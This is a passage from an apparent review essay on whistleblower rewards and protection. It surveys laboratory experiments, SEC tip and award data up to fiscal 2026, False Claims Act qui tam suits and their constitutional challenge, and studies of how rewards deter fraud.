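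The Afghan experiment also offers rare evidence on whether rewards lead to false reports. Fiorin checked the accusations against surprise visits, attendance records and what other colleagues said. Employees who were missing during a visit were three times more likely to be named than those who were present, and rewards didn't make the accusations less accurate. Fear seems to have kept many people quiet. About three-quarters thought they might face problems for reporting an absence, and those who thought so were about 8 percentage points less likely to report. Fiorin didn't assign this fear at random, so fearful employees may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large given that at most 15 percent of any group reported.

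### Rewards for accomplices

Paying people who took part in the violation has less predictable effects. In an experiment by Abbink and Wu (2017), participants played firms and public officials, and firms could bribe officials for an illegal service. According to Butler and colleagues, combining amnesty with rewards for reporting strongly deterred bribery when the two sides met only once, but had a limited effect when they dealt with each other repeatedly. This may be because partners who expect to do more business have more to lose by betraying each other.

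Leniency for bribers can help them enforce corrupt deals. Engel and colleagues (2013) compared equal punishment for both sides with a rule that punished the briber less, and found more corruption under the second rule. According to Schmolke and Utikal, Engel's team attributed this to the fact that a briber with little to fear from the law can credibly threaten to report an official who takes the money and does nothing in return.

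Experiments on cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree to keep prices high, also give mixed results. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) found that reducing fines for members who reported led to fewer cartels and lower prices. When they added a reward, paid out of the other members' fines, many cartels formed and prices were high. Perhaps the chance to profit from reporting a cartel made joining one more attractive, much as leniency makes accomplices cheaper to hire. However, Bigoni and colleagues (2012) found that rewards in a game with repeated rounds led to very high reporting rates and lower prices. Reviewers disagree about how well these rewards deterred cartels. Schmolke and Utikal write that they deterred cartels less than leniency alone did, while Butler and colleagues write that the high reporting rates were a strong deterrent.

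### Protection and false reports

Protection can tempt people to lie if it benefits even those with nothing to report. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) tested this in *Whistleblower Protection* with 600 participants in Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at the expense of a third party. An employee saw what the employer did and could send a report to a prosecutor, who then decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could fire the employee.

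Half of the employees were unproductive, and employers had a financial reason to fire them whether or not they reported. Employers nearly always did so when they could. They gained nothing by firing a productive employee, but when employees had no protection, employers fired 30 percent of the productive ones who reported and 1 percent of those who stayed silent. Some people will evidently pay to retaliate, even against a stranger in a laboratory.

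The researchers compared several rules, and three matter most here. Under the first, nobody had protection. Under the second, any report protected the employee from being fired. This rule represents laws that require only a reasonable belief that a violation took place. Under the third, the employee was protected only if an investigation confirmed the report.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only for confirmed reports |
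|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported a real violation | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported a real violation | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported falsely | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who reported falsely | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

When any report earned protection, nearly all employees who saw a violation reported it, but the protection also led most unproductive employees to invent violations to keep their jobs. The share of reports that were true fell from 71 percent without protection to 58 percent with it, and prosecutors became less willing to investigate. The problem grew as participants gained experience. In the last ten rounds, 90 percent of unproductive employees were willing to report falsely, and prosecutors investigated only 57 percent of reports.

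Multiplying the reporting rate by the investigation rate gives a rough estimate of the chance that a violation was reported and then investigated. With protection, that chance fell from 71 to 63 percent when an unproductive employee saw the violation, and from 60 to 58 percent when a productive employee did, so the second effect more than offset the first. This is consistent with the finding that employers didn't break the rule any less often. When only confirmed reports earned protection, the chances were 73 and 63 percent, slightly higher than without any protection.

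The experiment made lying unusually attractive, because a false report carried no penalty, looked exactly like a true one and saved people from almost certain dismissal. Real insiders usually have to supply details or documents, and many fear a reputation for disloyalty. A further version of the experiment added a loyalty concern by having any investigation hurt the employer, even if the report was false, but this made no difference to how often employees lied. The figures of 81 and 38 percent are a poor guide to how common false reports are in real firms, but they do show who is likely to make them. The risk of false reports is greatest when protection gives people something they want anyway, such as a secure job or permission to live in another country.

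Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend withholding protection until a violation is confirmed, because a real insider could spend years unprotected while a court decides. Investigators also make mistakes. In another version of the experiment, investigations missed 30 percent of violations, so an honest employee could report and still be fired. Truthful reporting dropped only slightly, to 76 percent of productive and 86 percent of unproductive employees, and the drop could have been due to chance. But employees in the experiment lost only a few points when an official made a mistake, and someone who expected to lose a career or a life might well wait for a guarantee.

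### Protection, deterrence and trust

If an authority ignores reports or punishes violations lightly, a reporting system may do no good. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of internal reporting in which punishment was mild and hesitant. Almost nobody reported, and misconduct was more frequent than without the system. The Afghan employees also cared about consequences. Without a reward, they were more than twice as likely to report when the ministry might act on their answers as when it couldn't.

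Protection did reduce violations in an experiment where every report led to an investigation. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) let a manager embezzle money at a third party's expense and an employee report it. Some employees had immunity, so the manager couldn't take money from them after a report. Others had anonymity, both protections, or neither. Protection increased honest reports and reduced embezzlement, but it also increased false reports. The contrast with Hamburg suggests that protection deters violations only if investigators keep responding when false reports increase, which an agency with a limited budget can't promise.

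The hidden cost in the title is a loss of trust. After the employee had decided whether to report, the manager could send him up to 60 points. The researchers tripled whatever the manager sent, and the employee chose how much to return. Both could gain only if the manager trusted the employee. Managers were more willing to send points when they had embezzled and the employee had kept quiet. When employees had both immunity and anonymity, managers rarely embezzled, so employees rarely had the chance to prove their loyalty by keeping quiet, and managers sent significantly less.

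It is debatable how much of this is a loss to society. Trust based on shared knowledge of a crime is useful to the manager and the employee, but it also keeps the crime hidden. A firm could presumably find better ways for employees to show they are trustworthy. There is also some doubt about how much immunity contributed, because participants always played eight rounds without it before eight rounds with it. Part of the change may reflect what they had learned about the game. The researchers adjusted for this in their analysis, but it would have been better to have a second group play the rounds in the opposite order.

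## What the SEC and False Claims Act records show

The experiments offered participants a few dollars to report. By September 2024 the SEC had ordered rewards of more than $2.2 billion for 444 people, an average of about $5 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Official records therefore show what people do when the rewards are much larger. But the SEC and False Claims Act programs each make the same offer to everyone in the country, so there is no comparison group. Fiscal years in these records end on September 30, so fiscal 2025 began in October 2024.

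### Tips to the SEC

The SEC received 3,001 tips in fiscal 2012, the program's first full year, according to its annual reports. The number grew slowly to 5,282 in 2018 and 6,911 in 2020, then jumped to 12,210 in 2021 and barely changed in 2022. By 2023, the two people mentioned earlier were sending thousands of tips a year.

The table below separates their tips from everyone else's. The tip counts up to 2025 come from the SEC, and the latest count comes from *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026). The rewards for 2023 come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), and the later totals come from WilmerHale.

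| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else | Rewards ordered | People rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Unknown | Unknown | $158 million | 65 |

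Leaving out the two people reverses the trend. Total tips rose by 36 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Without the two, tips fell slightly in 2024 and rose by more than a third in 2025. In November 2024, Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways From the Annual Report on the SEC’s Whistleblower Program* (2024) said that tips had probably peaked. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* also saw the program leveling off, because everyone else had sent about 11,000 tips in each of 2023 and 2024. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but the 2025 figures contradicted it.

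The SEC does not name the two people. South Carolina led its 2024 list of the states with the most tips, ahead of Florida, California, Texas and New York. The state has a small financial industry, so one of the two probably lived there.

The remaining 15,000 tips in 2025 came from fewer than 15,000 insiders, because some people send several tips and others are outsiders, such as investors and competitors. Outsiders made up about 38 percent of the people the SEC rewarded in 2024. Their share of all tips is probably higher, since employees are more likely to have the documents that win a case.

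The subjects of the tips also suggest that many came from outsiders. In 2025, 28 percent of tips alleged market manipulation and 27 percent alleged offering fraud (selling investments on false claims). Traders and cheated investors can often see signs of both. Only 11 percent concerned company disclosures and finances, which an accountant or manager would know the most about. These percentages are rough because senders choose the category, and because two people sending 12,000 tips can shift them a lot.

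### Other reasons for the rise

The SEC also receives complaints from people who do not apply to the reward program, and referrals from other bodies. Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026) reports a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, nearly 19 percent more than the year before. Excluding the reward program's tips, complaints and referrals rose by roughly a third, from about 20,000 to about 27,000, almost as fast as tips from people other than the two mass filers.

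Something besides the reward therefore probably drove both increases. There may have been more fraud, or complaining may have become easier. The comparison is crude, because a referral from a stock exchange has little in common with an employee's tip. It also covers only one year's change, so it cannot show how many of the 15,000 tips would have arrived if the SEC had never paid anyone.

Changes in legal protection can also affect the number of tips. The SEC received 18 percent more tips in 2018 than in 2017, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributes part of the rise to a Supreme Court ruling. The Court had just held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act's remedies for retaliation cover only people who report to the SEC. Employees who had planned to tell only their managers now had a reason to tell the SEC as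 well. Some of the extra tips may therefore have come from people who would otherwise have reported only inside the company.

Employers can reduce the number of tips. In 2024 the SEC brought 11 cases against firms and individuals for obstructing reports, more than in any earlier year. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlement agreements that allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the agency on their own initiative. Seven public companies paid more than $3 million in total over agreements that, among other things, made employees give up their right to a reward. Nobody can count the tips that such agreements prevented. From the program's start to 2024, the SEC brought 32 cases over obstruction but only five over retaliation, so most employees who face retaliation have to sue for themselves.

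### Why 48 rewards and 27,000 tips do not make a success rate

Most of the 48 people the SEC rewarded in fiscal 2025 had sent their tips years earlier, when the SEC received far fewer. Dividing 48 by the number of tips received in fiscal 2025 gives a success rate of one in 560, which is therefore too low.

Fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, according to an SEC statement in Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*. The reward process starts only after a case ends in sanctions above $1 million. The SEC then posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their information helped has 90 days to apply. Staff lawyers ask the investigators what each applicant contributed and recommend a reward percentage. A review committee issues a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest, and the commissioners have 30 days to call for a further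 review. Applicants can challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court.

If all of this took seven years, the 48 people would have sent their tips in 2018. The success rate would then be about 0.9 percent, five times the naive figure.

That would still understate how many tips are useful, since accurate tips about small frauds earn nothing. The SEC also refuses rewards to people who came forward only after its staff had asked them about the matter, even if their information was true and important. In 2025 it denied them to 275 people, some of whom had probably helped and some of whom had no connection with the case. It also barred five applicants from the program that year for repeatedly filing frivolous claims.

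People and tips do not match one to one, either. The 48 rewards in 2025 came from 31 cases. In 2024, seven people shared $28 million from a single case, and another person earned more than $600,000 for a tip that opened an investigation and later tips that widened it.

A better sign of quality is that, according to the 2024 report, 27 of the 47 people rewarded that year had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination. The other 20 had contributed significantly to one that was already open. These figures are good evidence that the program helps the SEC find violations it might otherwise have missed, though some of the 27 might have reported without a reward.

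### Do tips follow payments?

The rewards the SEC ordered fell from $600 million in 2023 to $60 million in 2025. Yet people other than the two mass filers sent over a third more tips in 2025 than in 2024. This is a rough test of whether money draws tips, but if people decided whether to report based on recent payments, tips should have fallen too.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the SEC did not publish the 2025 total until February 2026, and few people who sent tips in 2025 could have known how low it would be. Fiscal 2026 is a fairer test. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, the agency turned down all 24 claims it decided in the first three months. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small rewards and refusals on technical grounds defeat the program's purpose, because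 it takes large rewards to attract senior executives.

Total tips fell by about 4 percent in 2026. That is compatible with a strong response to the lower rewards or with none, because Randall doesn't report how many of the tips came from the two mass filers. If they sent 12,000 again, tips from everyone else fell by 7 percent, to 14,000. If they returned to 14,000, tips from everyone else fell by 20 percent, to 12,000. If they stopped, tips from everyone else rose by 73 percent.

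The yearly total is also a poor guide to what a new insider can expect, because a few huge rewards dominate it. Two people shared $98 million of the $255 million that the SEC ordered in 2024. By August 2026, three people accounted for nearly 90 percent of that year's reward money, and Wang reported that the average reward had reached a historic low. The SEC then ordered about $70 million more before the end of September, which raised the year's average to $2.4 million, about twice the 2025 figure.

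The reward terms hardly changed while the totals varied widely. The law still sets the same range of percentages. Since December 2020, the SEC has also presumed that an applicant should get the full 30 percent if that comes to no more than $5 million and the applicant did nothing wrong, such as delaying the report. In 2024 it applied this presumption in about 90 percent of the cases small enough to qualify. An insider with a mid-sized case and a well-informed lawyer therefore had little reason to expect a smaller percentage in 2025 than in 2023.

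Payment also lags behind the orders. The SEC paid out $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it ordered that year.

Insiders have better reason to worry that the SEC won't bring a case at all. Its staff shrank by 17 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026). It obtained orders for $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024 but only about $1.1 billion in 2026. WilmerHale puts the 2026 figure at $860 million after subtracting sums that count as paid through parallel cases outside the SEC. Even if the SEC collected all $860 million and every case began with a qualifying tip, rewards could not exceed $258 million. Related cases by other agencies could add to this, but another $600 million year looks unlikely until the SEC imposes larger sanctions again. Any effect on tips may take years to appear.

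### Qui tam suits

Private parties filed about 30 qui tam suits in fiscal 1987, the first year after Congress strengthened the False Claims Act. Filings rose into the hundreds during the 1990s and usually numbered 600 to 800 a year in the 2010s and early 2020s. They then rose to 980 in 2024 and 1,297 in 2025.

The number of suits rose for years after 1986, as we would expect if larger rewards bring people forward. But federal spending on health care also grew enormously over the same period, and a specialized group of lawyers learned to find and finance these suits, so we cannot tell from yearly totals how much of the rise came from larger rewards.

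The recent jump probably has little to do with insiders. The TAF Coalition, which campaigns for people who bring qui tam suits, reports in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that almost all of the growth came from outside health care and defense. It adds that the Justice Department seems to attribute the growth to "data miners," who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. A data miner might compare a public list of subsidized loans with company records and sue the firms that were too big to qualify.

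Data miners have no job at the firm to lose and no colleagues to betray, so they have almost nothing to lose from retaliation, and the theory of the frightened insider does not fit them. They will sue whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost of filing, and AI has cut the cost of finding cases. A rise in their suits shows that people respond to rewards when they have little to fear, but it is not evidence of whether a reward can persuade someone who has a lot to fear.

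If nearly all of the 317 extra suits in 2025 fell outside health care and defense, filings in those two fields hardly changed. Some of the extra suits may still have come from insiders, such as employees of importers that evade customs duties. The Justice Department welcomes the data miners. According to TAF Coalition, it has launched an initiative that prioritizes suits that use sophisticated technology to find fraud nobody would otherwise detect. It is too early to say how many of these suits will succeed.

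### What the suits recover

The Justice Department reports that settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act reached a record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, including $5.3 billion from qui tam suits. Most of those suits began in earlier years, so the $5.3 billion is weak evidence about the 1,297 filed that year.

The government has not received all of this money. The total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen Pharmaceuticals, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark. Both companies had appealed when TAF Coalition reviewed the figures. Without these judgments, the qui tam total falls to about $3.4 billion, so the record would not stand if the companies won their appeals.

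The appeals also help explain why the people who brought the suits received so little. Their rewards came to about $330 million, or 6 percent of the qui tam total, although the law normally entitles them to at least 15 percent. Courts have awarded no share of the two judgments on appeal. Even with those judgments excluded from the total, the rewards come to less than 10 percent of it, so other shares were probably still unpaid or undecided.

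The same two judgments distort the evidence on the quality of suits. Suits that the Justice Department had declined to take over brought in $2.29 billion in 2025, or 43 percent of qui tam recoveries, but most of that came from the Janssen and CVS Caremark judgments. Without those two, declined suits brought in about $400 million, or 12 percent of the remaining recoveries. The Department therefore seems to recognize most of the valuable suits, though its lawyers and investigators also help make them valuable.

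The full $5.3 billion equals only 0.076 percent of federal spending in 2025, but nobody knows how much of that spending was lost to fraud.

### The constitutional challenge

The courts could still abolish qui tam suits, however much money they recover. In 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of Florida ruled in *Zafirov*, a case that a private person brought in 2019, that the suits violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are chosen. She reasoned that someone who sues in the government's name exercises an officer's power without having been appointed. She was the first judge to strike down the provisions on this ground, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*.

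An appeals court unanimously vacated her ruling in September 2026. It held that people who bring these suits are not officers, and Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge* (2026) notes that several other appeals courts had reached the same conclusion more than 20 years earlier. But the court sent back the questions of whether the suits violate the clause that gives executive power to the President and whether they violate his duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Both depend on how much control the President must have over people who enforce federal law.

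When Dinsmore published *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, similar challenges were pending in two other appeals courts, the Third and Fifth Circuits. The Third Circuit also received the Janssen and CVS Caremark appeals. Three Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, had raised constitutional concerns about qui tam suits in an earlier case, *Polansky*, and would need two more votes to strike the provisions down. An insider who files a suit today may wait years for a reward, and the Supreme Court could abolish it in the meantime.

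So far this risk has not reduced the number of suits. All 1,297 suits of fiscal 2025 came after Mizelle's ruling, which she issued on the last day of fiscal 2024. This is only weak evidence that doubts about a reward do not matter, because her ruling bound no other judge and most people could file elsewhere. Data miners also lose little if the courts abolish the reward, unlike an employee who may already have given up a career for it.

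## Studies that isolate the effect of rewards

The False Claims Act sets the same reward percentages nationwide, but federal courts have disagreed about how much money those percentages apply to. For some years, an insider in Illinois could therefore expect a larger reward than one in Massachusetts with the same evidence. These disagreements give economists the comparison group that the official records lack.

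### Three court rulings

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. The US has 94 federal trial districts grouped into 12 circuits, and an appeals court's rulings bind only the districts in its own circuit. Dey and colleagues picked three rulings that each raised the expected reward in one circuit.

In 1994, the appeals court for the western states held that the Justice Department could not block the settlement of a suit it had declined to take over. This let a company pay more to the person suing it in return for wider protection from later claims. In 2002, the court for Minnesota, Missouri and five other states allowed damages to exceed the sum in the original complaint. In 2007, the court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

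Courts choose the three judges for each appeal at random, so the timing of a ruling should have little to do with the amount of local fraud. Dey and colleagues compared changes in the affected districts with changes elsewhere over the same years. They first confirmed that settlements had grown in the affected districts. The table gives the annual average per district and the estimated change after a ruling.

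| Outcome | Average | Change after a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 2.9 | +6.9% |
| Length of the Justice Department's investigation | 409 days | +36.5% |
| Suits the Department took over | 18.0% | +3.2 percentage points |
| Suits that settled | 18.5% | +3.0 percentage points |

The rise in filings amounts to about one more suit per district every five years. It is barely distinguishable from chance in the main analysis. A second method, which compares districts affected by a ruling only with districts no ruling had affected, gives a clearer increase of about 11 percent. Large companies do business in many districts, so people can often choose where to sue, and some suits might have moved from unaffected districts. Dey and colleagues looked for a matching fall in those districts and found none.

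Only three of the 12 circuits changed, and anything else that happened in those regions could look like an effect of the rulings. The third change is also doubtful. Dey and colleagues describe the ruling as an appeals court's decision, but they cite a trial court in northern Illinois, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The case was famous for its enormous jury award, which may have encouraged insiders in the area, but the ruling probably did not change the law in the circuit's three states.

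The study is still the best evidence that larger rewards bring more people forward. It measures what happens when an already large reward becomes somewhat larger. Introducing rewards where there were none could have a much bigger effect.

### Whether the extra suits were any good

Dey and colleagues take the longer investigations as a sign that insiders brought better information. After the first 60 days, the Justice Department has to ask the court for extensions, usually of six months each, and it has little reason to do so for an obviously worthless suit. A promising suit needs interviews and subpoenas, and the suits the Department takes over do have longer investigations.

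Other explanations are possible. If a ruling doubles what the government can recover, the Department has reason to spend longer on the same evidence. Cases could also wait longer if the number of suits rises but the number of lawyers stays the same.

The increase in investigation length may be partly a result of how the study measures it. The averages cover every district in every year, and they appear to count a year without suits as an investigation of zero days. Suppose a ruling led to a single suit, with an ordinary investigation of 409 days, in six of every hundred years in which a district would otherwise have had none. Because the study uses logarithms, the measured length would rise by about 36 percent even if no investigation became longer.

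Dey and colleagues checked whether the Department had simply become more active in the affected districts by looking at False Claims Act suits that the Department started itself. The rulings had much less effect on those suits, so a general change in enforcement is unlikely. But the 1994 ruling concerned only suits by private persons, and Dey and colleagues point out that it gave the Department a new reason to take over such suits, since this was now the only way to influence the settlement. Some of the rise in takeovers may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the suits.

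The rise in settlements is more informative, but it seems too large to come from the new suits alone. If filings rose by 6.9 percent and nothing else changed, about 65 percent of the extra suits would have had to settle to raise the share of all suits that settled from 18.5 to 21.5 percent. That is more than three times the normal rate. The rulings probably also changed the outcome of suits that people would have filed anyway, for instance because larger penalties made defendants more eager to settle.

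The study does contradict the claim that bigger rewards mainly attract worthless suits. If all the extra suits had been worthless, the share that settled should have fallen by about one percentage point.

Evidence over a longer period is less encouraging. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examines 3,269 qui tam suits about health care. Settlements leveled off at about 75 a year in the mid-1990s, while the number of suits kept growing, so most of the additional suits recovered nothing. Some of those may have had merit, since people also drop good cases that cost too much to pursue, and some that settled may not have, since some companies pay to get rid of bad cases. But the reward percentages were the same throughout, so the trend shows what happened as more people and lawyers learned of the rewards and doesn't show the effect of increasing them.

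### Who exposes corporate fraud

Other researchers have compared industries instead of districts. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found the cases through shareholder lawsuits, leaving out any that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the fraud.

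The company's own management or board exposed 64 of the cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17 percent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14 percent, auditors 11 percent, and the SEC 7 percent. The figure for employees may be too low, because a newspaper gets the credit if an employee secretly tipped off its reporter.

Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often earn a reward by filing a qui tam suit. Most other employees could not earn a reward at the time. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds (7 of 17), compared with 14 percent of frauds elsewhere (19 of 135). A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, even with so few cases.

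Something other than rewards might explain why health care employees come forward more often. They may feel a stronger duty to speak because patients' lives are at stake, or they may work closer to the executives who commit the fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to expose fraud. Employees did report more often at companies with fewer layers of management, but the health care gap remained after the researchers accounted for this. These checks make rewards the most plausible explanation, though 17 cases are too few to confirm it.

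Dyck and colleagues also say that rewards did not lead to frivolous suits, because a smaller share of the suits against health care companies were frivolous. This is weak evidence. Shareholders filed those suits, so we can learn little from them about the qui tam suits that employees filed in the hope of a reward. Nearly two-thirds of the qui tam suits in Leder-Luis's health care records recovered nothing.

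The same data allow an early test of protection without rewards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 strengthened protection for whistleblowers at public companies and required those companies to accept confidential complaints about their accounts. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds (18 percent) before the Act and 5 of 38 (13 percent) afterwards. Dyck and colleagues conclude that the new protection did not make employees more willing to report.

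Five cases are too few to support much of a conclusion, though. Two more cases exposed by employees would have kept their share at 18 percent. The share also fell because auditors, who had new duties and new fears of liability, exposed far more frauds than before. Among frauds that auditors did not expose, the employees' share fell from 20 to 17 percent. The data are consistent with protection having either no effect or a modest benefit.

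Dyck and colleagues proposed extending rewards to corporate fraud in general, and Congress did so the following year when it created the SEC program.

### Deterrence

To measure deterrence, researchers must estimate how much fraud there would have been without the threat of being reported. Leder-Luis did this for Medicare, the public health insurer for Americans over 65 or disabled. He grouped successful qui tam suits by the type of fraud they alleged and analyzed the four largest groups he could trace in Medicare's payment data.

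For three of the groups, he tracked the kind of spending that insiders had called fraudulent and compared it with a synthetic control, which he built from other kinds of medical spending that had grown in the same way but had not led to suits by insiders. Because fraud makes spending grow unusually fast, he often had to match it with spending that had grown just as fast in other years. For the fourth group, he compared the hospitals that insiders had sued with hospitals in other states. He estimated the saving as the gap between actual spending and its comparison over the five years after the first suit.

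| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulating cost reports to collect extra payments | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Unnecessary hospital stays (two groups of suits) | About $390 million | About $1.5 billion |

The estimated total saving is $18.9 billion, ten times the settlements. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all qui tam enforcement in 2018, so the program would still save far more than it costs even if the estimate were several times too high.

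But 92 percent of the saving comes from the first row. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for each diagnosis, plus extra for unusually expensive patients. The hospital company Tenet was accused of inflating its past costs to qualify for more of the extra money. When an insider sued Tenet in November 2002, Medicare was spending about $500 million a month on the extra payments, and that spending soon fell by more than half. Leder-Luis's comparison assumes that the spending would otherwise have kept rising in a roughly straight line for years.

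That is a strong assumption about payments that had already grown so large. By 2004, Medicare had also stopped using the formula that hospitals had exploited, which could have cut the payments without any suit. The insider deserves credit for the saving only to the extent that the suit caused or hastened the change in formula. A new qui tam suit is secret, so other hospitals could not have reacted to it on the day it was filed.

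The other rows show smaller but still favorable results. The two groups of suits about hospital stays saved nearly four times what they recovered. Botox spending, however, rose slightly, perhaps because regulators approved the drug for migraines about two months after its maker settled over promoting it for headaches.

Leder-Luis chose suits that had succeeded and brought in more than $100 million per group, so we can learn little from them about the typical suit. His figures show that some insiders' information was extremely valuable, but because he takes the reward system as given, they don't show how many of those insiders would have stayed silent without a reward.

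Studies of the SEC program come closer to answering that question, but the law covered every public company at almost the same time, which makes comparison difficult. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used earlier state laws to make a comparison. Some states already had their own False Claims Acts, under which an insider could earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Managers at such companies already had reason to fear employees seeking a reward, so the SEC program should have changed their behavior less than it changed other managers' behavior.

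Lee's doctoral dissertation, an earlier version of this work, found that exposure to a state law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. When the SEC program began, fraud fell more at companies that no state law had covered than at those a state law already covered. Berger and Lee conclude that the SEC program deterred fraud.

This comparison should understate the program's full effect, because the program also covered the companies already exposed to state laws. The main weakness is that pension funds do not choose investments at random. They may prefer larger, better-known companies, which could have recovered differently from the 2008 financial crisis or reacted differently to the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act.

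Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also report that fraudulent financial reporting became significantly less likely after the program began, after adjusting for other changes in regulation. In an early version of their work, which CLS Blue Sky Blog summarized in 2018, they looked for accruals (profit not yet received as cash) that sales and cash flows could not explain, which may mean that managers are exaggerating profits. This method can reveal manipulation that no authority has detected, but it can also flag honest companies with unusual finances. The before-and-after comparison is harder to trust than Berger and Lee's because the years before the program included a financial crisis and the years after it included a recovery.

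Both studies measure the effect of the SEC program as a whole, so neither can separate the deterrent effect of the rewards from that of the new remedies for retaliation.

Studies in other fields have found similar effects. According to Nyreröd and Spagnolo, Amir and colleagues (2018) found that a reward program in Israel deterred tax evasion, and Raleigh (2020) found that the SEC program deterred insider trading by company insiders. They also cite Wilde (2017), who found that companies reported their finances more honestly for at least two years after an employee accused them of wrongdoing. Wilde did not study rewards, but his result suggests that an increase in credible reports would change how companies behave.

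### Whether rewards bypass employers

Companies complain that rewards tempt employees to go straight to the government. The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) that qui tam suits undermine the compliance programs companies run to find and fix problems. It wants to limit rewards to 10 percent for anyone who sues without first using an internal reporting system, and to cap every reward at $15 million.

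Many people who sue have already tried to report internally. In the court documents that Dey and colleagues studied, 54 percent of employees said they had done so. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted an internal report only if the complaint clearly described one. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) found that nearly all the insiders in its small sample had first tried to fix the problem internally. Few had set out to sue, but the company's response changed their minds.

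The three court rulings allow a direct test of whether money leads people to bypass their managers. If it does, the share of suits that followed an internal report should have fallen after a ruling. Dey and colleagues estimate that this share rose by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Their data rule out a fall of more than about a tenth.

This test cannot exclude some harm to internal reporting, because if an employer fixes a problem after an internal report, nobody sues and the case never enters the data. Larger rewards could lead some people to skip an internal report that would have worked, which lowers the share. They could also persuade others, whose managers had ignored them, to sue, which raises it. These effects could cancel out and leave the share unchanged.

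The same gap makes employers look worse than they are, because companies that respond well to a complaint are much less likely to end up in court. Among employees who reported internally before suing, 61 percent said the company ignored them, 10 percent said it tried to cover up the problem, and only 6 percent mentioned an internal investigation.

Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) were more pessimistic in an earlier version of the study, writing that the low rates of internal reporting and settlement raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. But they also found that people were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Employees seem to skip internal reporting partly because they have good reason to expect nothing from it.

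The 10 percent limit would penalize insiders for that judgment. It would also affect stronger cases somewhat more, since 31 percent of the suits without an internal report settled, compared with 25 percent of those with one. Buccirossi and colleagues also warn that a guilty company that hears of the problem first can buy the insider's silence. A bonus for internal reports might be a better compromise, because insiders who distrust their managers would lose nothing.

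### The British debate

British regulators cited several of these objections when they rejected rewards. In July 2014, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament they had found no empirical evidence that American rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They added that rewards are expensive to administer, benefit only the few insiders whose cases end in large fines, and could undermine companies' own reporting channels.

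Nyreröd and Spagnolo think the evidence contradicts most of this. They discuss a 2011 report by the US Government Accountability Office on whether to reward people who expose cartels. In it, enforcement officials raised similar worries that rewards would reduce internal reporting, attract more meritless claims and raise costs. Nyreröd and Spagnolo reply that research has shown all three concerns to be overstated, and they point to the studies of deterrence as the strongest argument for rewards.

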